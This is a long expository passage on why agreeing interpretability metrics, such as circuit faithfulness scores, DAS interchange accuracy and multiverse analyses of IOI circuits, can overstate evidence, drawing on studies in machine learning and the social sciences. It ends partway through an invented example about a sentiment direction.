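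Both kinds of error matter for sparse autoencoders, which usually produce far more codes than there are factors to compare them with. Joshi and colleagues increased the number of codes from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors while keeping every code a mixture of factors. DCI-D rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, wrongly suggesting that the codes had become more specialised. All the codes in these experiments came from formulas rather than trained networks, so the results show which errors are possible but not how common they are in practice. Many published results could still be affected. Among 62 papers on identifiability from 2020 to 2025, Joshi and colleagues found 25 that relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ and two on DCI.

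## Causal metrics that share an intervention

Causal metrics can catch errors that geometric metrics miss, but they are not necessarily independent of one another. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference often come from the same altered run of a circuit, so a distortion in that run affects all three.

The scores can still differ, because each uses a different part of the output. Only experiments can show how much the second and third scores add to the first. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues published enough data to work this out for several tasks.

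### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Geng and colleagues asked whether a faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits. They used four tasks in pretrained language models: IOI, completing a date with a later year, completing the documentation of a Python function, and predicting the letters of an acronym. They also used ten smaller, semi-synthetic networks whose correct circuits are known. For each task they assembled many circuits of the same size, because larger circuits tend to reproduce more of the network's behaviour. They made some by replacing components of a known or published circuit with others, and generated the rest with four automatic discovery methods, each run 30 times per task.

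One circuit counted as better than another if it gave the full network's answer more often on 100 new prompts or, on the year task, if it gave more valid years. In this test too, activations from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. A metric misranks a pair if it gives the worse circuit the higher score.

The table gives the misranking rates for pairs of discovered circuits in the pretrained models.

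| Metric | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Logit difference | 16.4% | 27.0% | 38.2% |
| Probability difference | 17.6% | 30.4% | 39.9% |

The misranking rates depend much more on the intervention than on the metric. Random guessing would misrank about 42% of the pairs, because about 15% tied on the new prompts and could not count as misranked. Under zero ablation, all three metrics did little better than random guessing. Resampling has an advantage in this comparison because the test on new prompts also used resampling.

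Similar overall rates can hide large differences on particular tasks. Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with each of 180 edited versions under zero ablation. KL divergence misranked 7 of the 180 pairs, logit difference 142 and probability difference 143. The last two must both have been wrong on at least 105 pairs, so a majority vote of the three metrics would have been wrong on those too. On the year task, KL divergence did worst, with 100 errors, compared with 17 for logit difference and 33 for probability difference. So none of the three is reliably the best to trust when they disagree.

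Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network. When a researcher overwrites those signals, the components compute on unfamiliar inputs, and the circuit that performs best on those inputs may not be the one that best reproduces the network.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that KL divergence had misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They then restored the normal activations of some overwritten connections and scored both circuits again. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, made KL divergence favour the better circuit on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

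This is good evidence that the intervention contributes to the errors, but the figure of 96 overstates the support for that explanation. The search tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, and Geng and colleagues did not check whether it would reverse correct rankings just as easily. Restoring connections also moves both circuits closer to the full network, which shrinks the gap between their scores and makes a reversal easier, so the 60 cases with small restorations are more convincing. Even these cases do not provide a better metric, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not have computed by itself.

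### What three agreeing scores are worth

Geng and colleagues count how often all three metrics misrank the same pair, but they do not compare this count with the number expected if the metrics' errors were independent. The calculations that follow are not theirs but use their published counts.

For discovered circuits in the pretrained models, there were 15,948 comparisons, with each pair compared under each of the three interventions. KL divergence misranked 29.0% of them, logit difference 27.2% and probability difference 29.3%. If the errors were independent, all three metrics would be wrong together in about

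$$0.290\times0.272\times0.293\times15{,}948\approx368$$

comparisons. They were wrong together in 1,354.

The baseline of 368 shared errors is too low because it treats every comparison as equally difficult. In 2,466 comparisons, the two circuits tied on the new prompts, so no metric could misrank them. Excluding these ties raises the expected number to about 515. All three metrics also make more errors under zero ablation than under resampling, and calculating the expected number separately for each intervention raises it to about 675. Also separating the tasks and discovery methods raises it to roughly 780, assuming the ties are evenly spread. The metrics still shared about 1.7 times that many errors.

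Excluding ties, a single metric picked the better circuit about 66% of the time. When all three metrics strictly agreed, they were right in 5,220 of 6,574 comparisons, or 79%. Three independent metrics with the same individual accuracy would have been right 88% of the time when they agreed.

The odds that a single one of these metrics is right are about 2 to 1. If the metrics were independent, their odds would multiply, so agreement between two would give odds of about 4 to 1, and agreement among three nearly 8 to 1. When all three agreed, the actual odds were 3.9 to 1, about what two independent metrics would give. When only two of the three agreed, they were right just 61% of the time, less often than a single metric is across all cases.

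The same calculation works for the other circuits in the study. The last column shows how many independent metrics of the same average quality would produce the odds seen when all three metrics agreed.

| Circuits | One metric right | Three agree and are right | Expected if independent | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered, pretrained models | 66% | 79% | 88% | 2.0 |
| Edited, pretrained models | 77% | 93% | 98% | 2.1 |
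| Discovered, semi-synthetic networks | 70% | 80% | 93% | 1.6 |
| Edited, semi-synthetic networks | 89% | 96% | 99.8% | 1.5 |

These values are rough. The 15,948 comparisons involve only 392 circuits, so one odd circuit can produce dozens of shared errors. The calculation also pools four quite different tasks, and the overlap on any one of them could be higher or lower than the average.

The test on new prompts is imperfect too. Half of the shared errors are on pairs of circuits whose results differed by at most one percentage point, or three answers out of 300 (100 prompts, each run with three sets of replacement activations). Some of these differences will be due to chance, and whenever the test ranks a pair wrongly, every metric that ranks it correctly will seem wrong. Suppose the test is wrong on a tenth of the pairs, and three independent metrics are each right on 70% of them. Each metric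 will then seem wrong on 34% of pairs, as observed here, and all three will seem wrong on 5.9%, compared with the 3.9% expected if their apparent errors were independent. The actual figure was 10.0%, so this much noise would explain about a third of the excess.

The true number of shared errors could also be higher than 1,354. The test overwrites everything outside the circuit, just as the metrics do. If the overwriting favours a bad circuit in the test as well as on all three metrics, the unanimous verdict counts as correct. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can give the same answers as the network without using the same mechanism.

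### Many explanations with perfect scores

Even undistorted metrics cannot identify the right explanation if a wrong one predicts the same results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Then they tried two common ways of explaining the network.

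One way is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Of all the possible subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 interpretations that read its neurons as logic gates and were consistent with their activations, for a total of 45,543.

The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these algorithms have different intermediate steps. For each algorithm, Méloux and colleagues searched for neurons where swapping activations had exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

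All of these explanations get perfect scores on the test that produced them, so repeating the test or converting its result into another score cannot tell them apart. When two explanations both predict the result with certainty, their likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule the result does not change their relative odds. The scores are accurate here, unlike in Geng and colleagues' data, where the metrics shared errors and sometimes gave the wrong ranking because of how the researchers ran the circuits.

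The counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ, since adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Still, when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

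These are toy networks, and language models learn far more demanding tasks, which may leave less room for alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale. They add that for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. The problem does matter for claims about which algorithm the network uses. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve it in their experiments, because several were equally simple.

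*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. An ablation shows that removing certain components in a certain way changes the output on the prompts tested. This result supports every explanation that predicts the change, and does not show that the computation could only be in those components. As Schupbach's account of robustness implies, another metric narrows the set only if the remaining explanations predict different results for it.

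### Effects by a route the network does not use

Information in a network may not correspond to individual neurons or heads, so researchers often patch a single direction in activation space. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common way to find one, trains the direction so that copying a donor input's activations along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. A direction found this way can produce the predicted output through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

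Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons:

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad \text{output}=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3$$

Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first contains the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

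Suppose the base input is 1, the donor input is 5, and a researcher patches the direction halfway between the first two neurons. Copying the donor's activations along this direction adds 2 to each, so the hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third neuron. This patch will get a perfect score on any metric that depends only on the output. But its effect travelled through the second neuron, which carries no information when the network runs normally.

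Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and suggested two checks. The first removes the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and tests whether patching the rest still works. The second compares how much the activations vary along the connected and unconnected parts. If the connected part is dormant, the activations will hardly vary along it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label "illusion", arguing that good explanations can fail the same check. (Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, was an author of both papers.) The direction of the third neuron also has a part that does not affect the output, because changes in the second and third neurons can cancel out. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and patched the remainder, the output moved from 1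 to only 1.8, so by this check the obviously correct neuron would count as an illusion.

That result depends on whether the vector left after removing part of a direction is rescaled. Wu and colleagues patched with the shorter vector as it was. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole line that this vector spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. The output then reaches 5, but it also reaches 5 for the misleading direction, because this network has a single output and so only one direction that affects it. With or without rescaling, the check cannot pick out the misleading direction in this example. The comparison of variation does not help either, because the connected part is the same for both directions and varies along with the third neuron. Relative to the unconnected part, it even varies less for the third neuron's direction than for the misleading one. The misleading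 direction can be identified because patching it sets the second neuron to 2, although that neuron is always zero when the network runs normally.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the evidence from real models is stronger. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues trained directions in MLP layers to carry the order of the names in IOI sentences. Patching these directions changed the answer as intended at most 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues took this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues relied on a different score, the average fall in the logit difference. Although both scores came from the same patched runs, their disagreement was informative because it showed that the patch shifted the logits but rarely changed the answer.

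Wu and colleagues regard a dormant route as a fact about the network that a good method should be able to discover. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the two sides have different aims. The direction in the three-neuron network works perfectly for controlling the output, but Makelov and colleagues are right that it gives the wrong answer if the aim is to explain how the network normally produces its output.

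### Directions that outperform the whole state

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) examines why intervening on a trained direction often changes the output more than copying the donor's entire state at the same place, even though the entire state includes that direction. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching. A reader might conclude that DAS has isolated the concept unusually well.

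Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if one splits a state into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching them separately add up, approximately, to the effect of patching the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if others push the output back. The three-neuron network is linear, so the sum is exact:

| What the researcher patches | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Halfway between neurons 1 and 2 | +4 |
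| The perpendicular direction in neurons 1 and 2 | −4 |
| Neuron 3 | +4 |
| The whole hidden state | +4 |

The misleading direction has a large effect because the patch leaves out the perpendicular direction that would cancel it. Other directions have even larger effects. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula, the most effective one would raise the network's output by about 8.3, to 9.3, even though neither input produces an output above 5.

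DAS usually trains the direction to make the donor's answer as probable as possible, which rewards larger effects and so favours such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead retrained the direction to match the change that the network itself produces when the whole input changes. This removed most of the excess at the last state before the output across fourteen models. Ordinary DAS also produced effects at earlier places in the networks where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A researcher relying on DAS alone could have concluded that the network stores the concept there.

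Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the problem because it measures only whether the answer changes. If copying the whole state already changes the answer, a direction with three times that effect gets the same score. A researcher could report a large logit difference and perfect interchange accuracy and take the agreement as confirmation, even though the training objective had inflated the first score and raised the second to its maximum.

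### Interchange accuracy with unrestricted maps

DAS can also test a whole algorithm instead of one piece of information. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm behave alike. The swaps require an alignment map, which converts the activations into coordinates that correspond to the algorithm's variables. DAS normally restricts the map to rotations and reflections, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

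Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens without the restriction. They proved that a sufficiently flexible map can then match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
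- Some setting of the activations in each layer can produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

Most of these are plausible for language models. If every input leaves a distinct trace in the activations, a flexible enough map can in effect identify the input and rearrange the activations so that each swap has the result the algorithm requires. The perfect score then reflects the map's flexibility rather than how the network works.

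Sutter and colleagues tested whether such a map, which the theorem shows to exist, can be trained in practice. They used Pythia language models and an algorithm for IOI that records the order in which the names appear. Their flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model learned to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was close to perfect from the start.

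Flexible maps can also create agreement between layers. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, rotations gave high accuracy in the first two layers and much lower accuracy in the third. The drop would normally suggest that the network had finished using the intermediate results by the third layer. With flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. A reader who saw only those scores might count three confirmations of the algorithm, but the flexibility of the maps could have produced all three.

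This flexibility has limits. One algorithm stayed at about 50% under every kind of map, probably because the flexible maps were still too small. Accuracy was also low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on IOI sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. The original test did not expose this problem because its sentences were new but used names from the training set.

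Accuracy with rotations followed the 410-million-parameter model's real performance more closely, approaching 100% only once the model had finished training. That gives some reason to prefer simple maps. But even these maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say they find the case for simple maps intuitive but cannot justify it formally. Simple maps will also miss any information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

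### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu make the general point in *Position* (May 2026) that "validation is not identification." A validation metric measures what changed after an intervention. To conclude that a particular mechanism caused the change, a researcher also needs assumptions that rule out the alternatives, and the metric does not test those assumptions. The table adapts Lin and Liu's list.

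| Reported result | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Patching a circuit changes the output | The effect did not use a dormant or parallel route, and the circuit includes every route that matters |
| Interchange accuracy is high | The search found an alignment in the network and did not create one |
| Activating a sparse-autoencoder feature changes behaviour | The features are the network's own units, and not one of several equally good ways to divide its activations |
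| Ablating a neuron has no effect | The information is concentrated in that neuron and not spread over many |

The studies of dormant routes and flexible maps show that the assumptions in the first two rows can fail while the scores stay high. Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. They take the idea from economics, where researchers routinely state the conditions under which a correlation would reveal a cause.

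Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers, including the original IOI study, to show that such papers rarely do this. None had a section on identification assumptions. Five used a validation metric to support a causal claim without separating the metric from the assumptions, and three more did so in part. The other two, including Makelov and colleagues' paper, kept them separate, and both studied how such metrics fail. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no section on identification assumptions. It found the same use of validation metrics in 19 to 26 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two people who coded the papers.

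The audits are weak evidence. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers in the smaller audit themselves, and a single person coded them. The coders in the larger audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed any section on assumptions in the main text. Their result of 0 out of 30 therefore means little. Their agreement was also modest, with a Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement) of 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a metric for them. Lin and Liu acknowledge most of this and do not claim to have measured how common the problem is.

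Their argument follows from how the metrics work, so it does not depend on the audits. Suppose one in ten false claims about a patched direction would pass every output-based metric through a dormant route. Then no number of such metrics can multiply the odds in favour of a claim by more than ten. Writing the assumption down does not raise that limit, and Lin and Liu worry that such sections could become boilerplate. But a reader who knows that the claim depends on there being no dormant route can ask for the one test for such a route, instead of a fourth score from the same patch.

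## Multiverse analysis and what stability shows

A researcher can keep the same approach and vary the choices within it, such as the threshold, the prompts or the replacement values in an ablation, instead of adding another metric. If the conclusion stays the same, it did not depend on those choices. Social scientists have developed systematic ways to do this, and a study in August 2026 applied them to circuits for the IOI task.

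### Running every defensible analysis

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, from data selection to final score. In a multiverse analysis, a researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination that makes sense and reports all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) proposed the method and tried it on data from a psychology study, which had reported that, when fertile, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious.

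An analyst of the raw data had to make five choices: which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options), how to estimate the date of the next period (two), whether a woman who is dating counts as single (three), and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles (three) or uncertain dates (two). That makes 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. The original analysis had found a significant effect (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the remaining 120 combinations gave a p-value below 0.05.

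In a second, larger sample, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result, and significance depended heavily on how the analyst classified women who were dating one person. Steegen et al. concluded that such studies need a clearer question about relationships. They also pointed out that a multiverse analysis does not give a single value for the strength of the evidence or a threshold for calling a result robust.

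Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a method closely related to this one. The researcher plots the estimates from smallest to largest and shows under each one which choices produced it. A statistical test then compares the whole curve with the curves expected if there were no effect. The analysis should include only specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another.

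Both methods differ from checking a claim with several kinds of metric, such as CKA and an ablation. The analyst chooses the specifications in a multiverse, and they all use the same data and the same general approach. Comparing results across this designed grid can show what a result depends on, but we can't treat the specifications as independent evidence that the result is true.

### Why 90% agreement is not a 90% probability

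Suppose 90% of specifications support a claim. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true depends partly on how often the same specifications would reach 90% agreement on a false claim. Specifications that share their data and most of their analysis choices tend to agree whether or not the claim is true.

Simonsohn and colleagues measured this tendency for two published findings. One came from a field experiment in which employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names. All 90 specifications agreed on the direction of the effect. To find out how often this would happen by chance, they randomly reassigned the names 500 times, which removed any link between name and response, and ran all 90 specifications on each shuffled dataset. In about a quarter of the shuffled datasets, all 90 agreed on a direction.

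If half of those chance agreements were in the predicted direction, unanimity can multiply the odds of a real effect by at most 8. For 90 independent specifications, the limit would be $2^{90}$. The finding was robust, but better evidence for it than unanimity was that 85 of the 90 estimates were statistically significant, which almost never happened in the shuffled data.

The other finding was that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 (98.6%) agreed on the direction, but agreement was at least as strong in about 16% of the shuffled datasets. Only 37 estimates were significant, and 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets had at least that many. As with permutation calibration, comparing against shuffled data will often not reveal a flaw that biases every specification on the real data.

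The percentage also depends on how finely the analyst divides the options. Suppose a claim about a circuit passes under resampling and mean ablation but fails under zero ablation, regardless of the other analysis choices. Two-thirds of the specifications then support the claim. If the analyst lists four versions of mean ablation, with slightly different reference inputs, the share rises to 83%. If the analyst instead lists four near-identical versions of zero ablation, it falls to 33%, even though the network is the same.

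After removing exact duplicates, an analyst still has to decide how much weight to give each option. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, define a multiverse as a grid of all combinations of options and allow the analyst to give more weight to options that are easier to defend. An analyst who reports a plain percentage is also choosing weights, because it counts every specification equally.

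Many-analysts studies, in which independent researchers make these choices, show how much the choices vary in practice. In one by Aczel and others, described by Rewolinski and colleagues, analysts reanalysed each of 100 published social science findings at least five times, using the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or reached the opposite conclusion. In another, by Breznau and others, 73 teams tested one hypothesis on one dataset and reached conflicting conclusions. According to Rewolinski and colleagues, a later analysis found that most of the variation between those teams came from combinations of decisions. A researcher who varied one decision at a time could have missed that variation.

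### A multiverse of circuits

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts studying the same network with the same software would report compatible explanations. The question matters legally because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale used GPT-2 small, the IOI task and the software library that Miller and colleagues released with their study of faithfulness metrics. The study varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation.

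| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective that guides the search for a circuit | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Source of the replacement activations | 4 |
| Metric that scores the circuit | 4 |
| Score threshold | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the ablation methods do not use the replacement activations, so pairing each with all four sources would have produced exact duplicates. Mahale therefore included each method only once, which left 22 combinations of ablation method and source instead of 28. This reduced the two methods' share of the grid from 29% to 9%.

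The full plan had 18,480 specifications. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit reached the required score, so only 7,561 produced a claim. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, argue that researchers should report such failures, since published papers usually leave them out. The failures were also uneven across metrics. Only 13 of the 3,960 specifications using comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed, failed to produce a claim, compared with 78% of those using sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness went from a quarter of the planned grid to 52% of the specifications that produced a claim.

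A fixed computer program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file. It named the part of the network where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give statement $c$, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The result was 73.2%, compared with 88.9% if all nine possible statements had been equally common. The most common statement, that the circuit was distributed and in the early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications. The next, that it was sparse and in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposed that a statement be filed only if a large majority of specifications agree on it, with 80% as the most lenient standard. Only one of the versions tested came close, at 73%, and it had only two possible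 statements.

The two most common statements could both be accurate, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. A small circuit in the late layers may be part of a larger one that lies mostly in the early layers. The three-head and 26-head results for this task are related in a similar way.

Differences in size also largely explain why the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has a Jaccard index of only 0.001. Given the number of circuits that Mahale reports at each size, the median could not have exceeded 5% even if every larger circuit had contained all the smaller ones.

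The circuits do differ, however. About a fifth of the pairs were the same size, but only 1% of all pairs overlapped by more than 80%. Mahale also compared which sentences the circuits in each pair got right and found that they agreed barely more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. This counts against the idea that the search had found many versions of one mechanism that all behave alike.

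### Fixing the metric and the size

Mahale next calculated how often the statements would differ if all analysts made one choice in the same way.

| What all analysts have in common | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Source of the replacement activations | 70.9% |
| Score threshold | 70.7% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
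| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Using the same metric reduced conflict more than matching any other single choice, but most pairs still conflicted. Circuit size had a much larger effect, but analysts set it only indirectly, through their other choices. Particular combinations of ablation method and replacement activations accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, so fixing both together might help more than fixing either alone.

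Holding size fixed also reversed the comparison with random circuits. Mahale drew random sets of connections with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and turned them into statements too. The random circuits disagreed less often than the discovered ones across all sizes (67.7% of pairs compared with 73.2%), but more often among circuits of the same size (42.3% compared with 27.5%). The next table breaks this down, with rates calculated from Mahale's figures.

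| Connections in the circuit | Specifications | Discovered circuits disagree | Random circuits disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 43% | 69% |
| 500 to 2,000 | 928 | 52% | 3% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every attention head and MLP layer in the network, so they all lead to the same statement. This made random circuits look stable overall. The discovered circuits were more stable than random ones only at smaller sizes.

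These results come from one network and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had pre-registered a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it.

### Whether all the specifications belong

A multiverse can also make a sound result look unstable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that this happens when researchers treat unequal options as interchangeable. If an analysis has five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only one specification in 32 uses the better option throughout. With three options each, it is one in 243.

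They distinguish three situations. If there is good reason to expect the options to measure the same thing equally well, they belong in one multiverse. If some options are known to be worse, or to answer a different question, the researcher should leave them out or analyse them separately. If nobody knows which option is right, the researcher should explore each one and report the results side by side.

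Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation raised depression by 0.20 standard deviations. The data included four biological markers of inflammation, one of them poor. They first combined 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. Across the resulting 1,216 specifications, the median effect was 0.01, estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, and only 27% were significant. Anyone who trusted the full multiverse would have concluded that inflammation had no reliable effect.

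Most of those specifications had known defects, such as relying on a single weak marker or controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, fatigue was an effect of both inflammation and depression. Among people who are equally tired, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, because something else must explain their tiredness. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a spurious negative correlation that hides the real effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad removed the defective specifications, which left only six. All six gave significant estimates, between 0.14 and 0.16. These are a little below 0.20 because the markers measure inflammation imperfectly.

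But a real researcher might not know what role fatigue plays. Fatigue could instead be a step by which inflammation causes depression, in which case someone interested in the direct effect should control for it. The simulated data fit both accounts equally well. So Del Giudice and Gangestad built a second multiverse of six specifications that all controlled for fatigue. The estimates ranged from −0.04 to 0.01, and none was significant. These estimates were also stable, but they were wrong because controlling for fatigue biased all six.

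Deciding what to exclude brings back some of the freedom that a multiverse was supposed to remove. Linde and colleagues call choosing the important combinations a further researcher degree of freedom and recommend registering the choice in advance. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) recounts a recent dispute about this in political science. Auspurg proposed rules for which specifications are justified. In one application, to an analysis by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications passed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that researchers also disagree about what counts as justified.

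### Separate multiverses for rival causal graphs

In September 2026, Okubo proposed making that disagreement explicit with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The researcher draws one graph for each serious account of how the variables are related and gives reasons for the disputed arrows. For each graph, the researcher uses standard rules to find which sets of control variables could reveal the effect if that graph were correct, then runs a separate multiverse using only those sets. Del Giudice and Gangestad had done this by hand for their two accounts of fatigue, and Okubo automates it for any number of graphs.

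The spread of the estimates then splits into two parts. Let $\mu_g$ and $v_g$ be the mean and variance of the estimates under graph $g$, let $w_g$ be the weight given to that graph, and let $\bar\mu$ be the weighted average of the means. The total variance is

$$\sum_g w_g v_g+\sum_g w_g(\mu_g-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first sum measures how much the results vary among specifications that suit the same graph, and the second measures how much the results differ between graphs.

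In one simulation, the true effect was 0.5 and there were 32 possible sets of control variables. The pooled specifications looked robust because all the estimates had the same sign and 98.7% were significant. But the average estimate was 0.50 under the true graph and 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09 under three others, and disagreement between graphs accounted for 97.5% of the variance. The pooled result had the right sign but could not show whether the effect was large or small.

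Pooling can also hide a consistent result. Okubo reanalysed data on whether union members earn more. An analyst should control for occupation if it affects both wages and union membership, but not if joining a union changes people's occupations, because the control then removes part of the effect. When both kinds of specification were pooled, a fifth of the estimates were negative and the result failed a standard test of robustness. Yet union members earned significantly more under each of six candidate causal graphs. Under a seventh, in which occupation is both a cause and an effect of membership, no set of controls in the data could isolate the effect of membership on wages. The finding about hurricane names, by contrast, remained weak under every graph.

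Separating the graphs does not protect against an error that they all share. When Okubo added an unmeasured cause of both variables to a simulation, even the estimates from the otherwise correct graph were too high by 0.20, and the multiverse analysis did not reveal the error. The share of variance between graphs can also be misleading. In a simulation where the choice of graph made no difference to the true answer, random noise alone typically produced a share of 49% in a single dataset. Okubo therefore recommends also looking at the size and uncertainty of the differences between graphs.

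### Different questions in the circuit study

Some of the options in Mahale's grid are clearly equivalent. The random seed only changes which prompts the analyst uses, and fixing it made almost no difference. The ablation methods and metrics are not equivalent. Miller and colleagues' compiled network, for example, had one correct circuit under zero ablation and another under resampling. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also measure different things. If a network has backup heads, a circuit can work well alone even though removing it does little damage.

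So part of the 73.2% comes from analysts answering different questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs that used the same metric. Some specifications may also be poor. The circuits with 10 connections gave the right answer only about 51% of the time, about as often as guessing between the two names would. A careful analyst might refuse to report such a circuit. Pairs of these tiny circuits account for 87% of the disagreements that remain when size is fixed.

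The other results are unstable even without them. Among circuits with 20 to 2,000 connections, 46% of same-size pairs disagreed. Mahale can also reply that every option came from published software, so an analyst could have used any of them and filed the result. That is a good reason to doubt that two analysts would file the same statement, but much weaker evidence that GPT-2 small has no definite mechanism for the task or that any particular statement about it is false.

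Okubo's rules apply to control variables in a regression, so researchers cannot use them directly to choose between ablation methods. They could still start the same way, by writing down the rival definitions of the circuit and deciding which specifications suit each one. For the compiled network, one definition would count working out the position as part of the task, and the other would take the position as given. Each definition would then have its own multiverse of specifications. Researchers would expect results to differ between the two multiverses, but disagreement within either one would be a problem for the claim.

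The largest circuits met Mahale's standard of agreement, since all 2,067 specifications that returned 10,000 connections led to the same statement. Every random set of 10,000 connections also led to that statement. The statement was equally likely whether the search had found the mechanism or had picked connections at random, so by Bayes' rule the agreement was no evidence that the search had found the mechanism.

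## How to test whether an agreement can be trusted

Mahale put random circuits through the same procedure and found that the agreement among the largest circuits was worthless. Researchers can test other agreements in a similar way, but first they have to work out what the metrics share and what else could have made them agree.

### A dependency table for one claim

Suppose a researcher claims that one direction in a language model's activations represents whether a film review is positive, and that this direction drives the model's output. The example is invented. The evidence comes from three metrics, all computed on the same 1,000 reviews:

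- A linear probe predicts from one layer's activations whether a review is positive, with 90% accuracy. The probe's weights give the direction.
- A second language model arranges the reviews in much the same way, with a CKA of 0.85.
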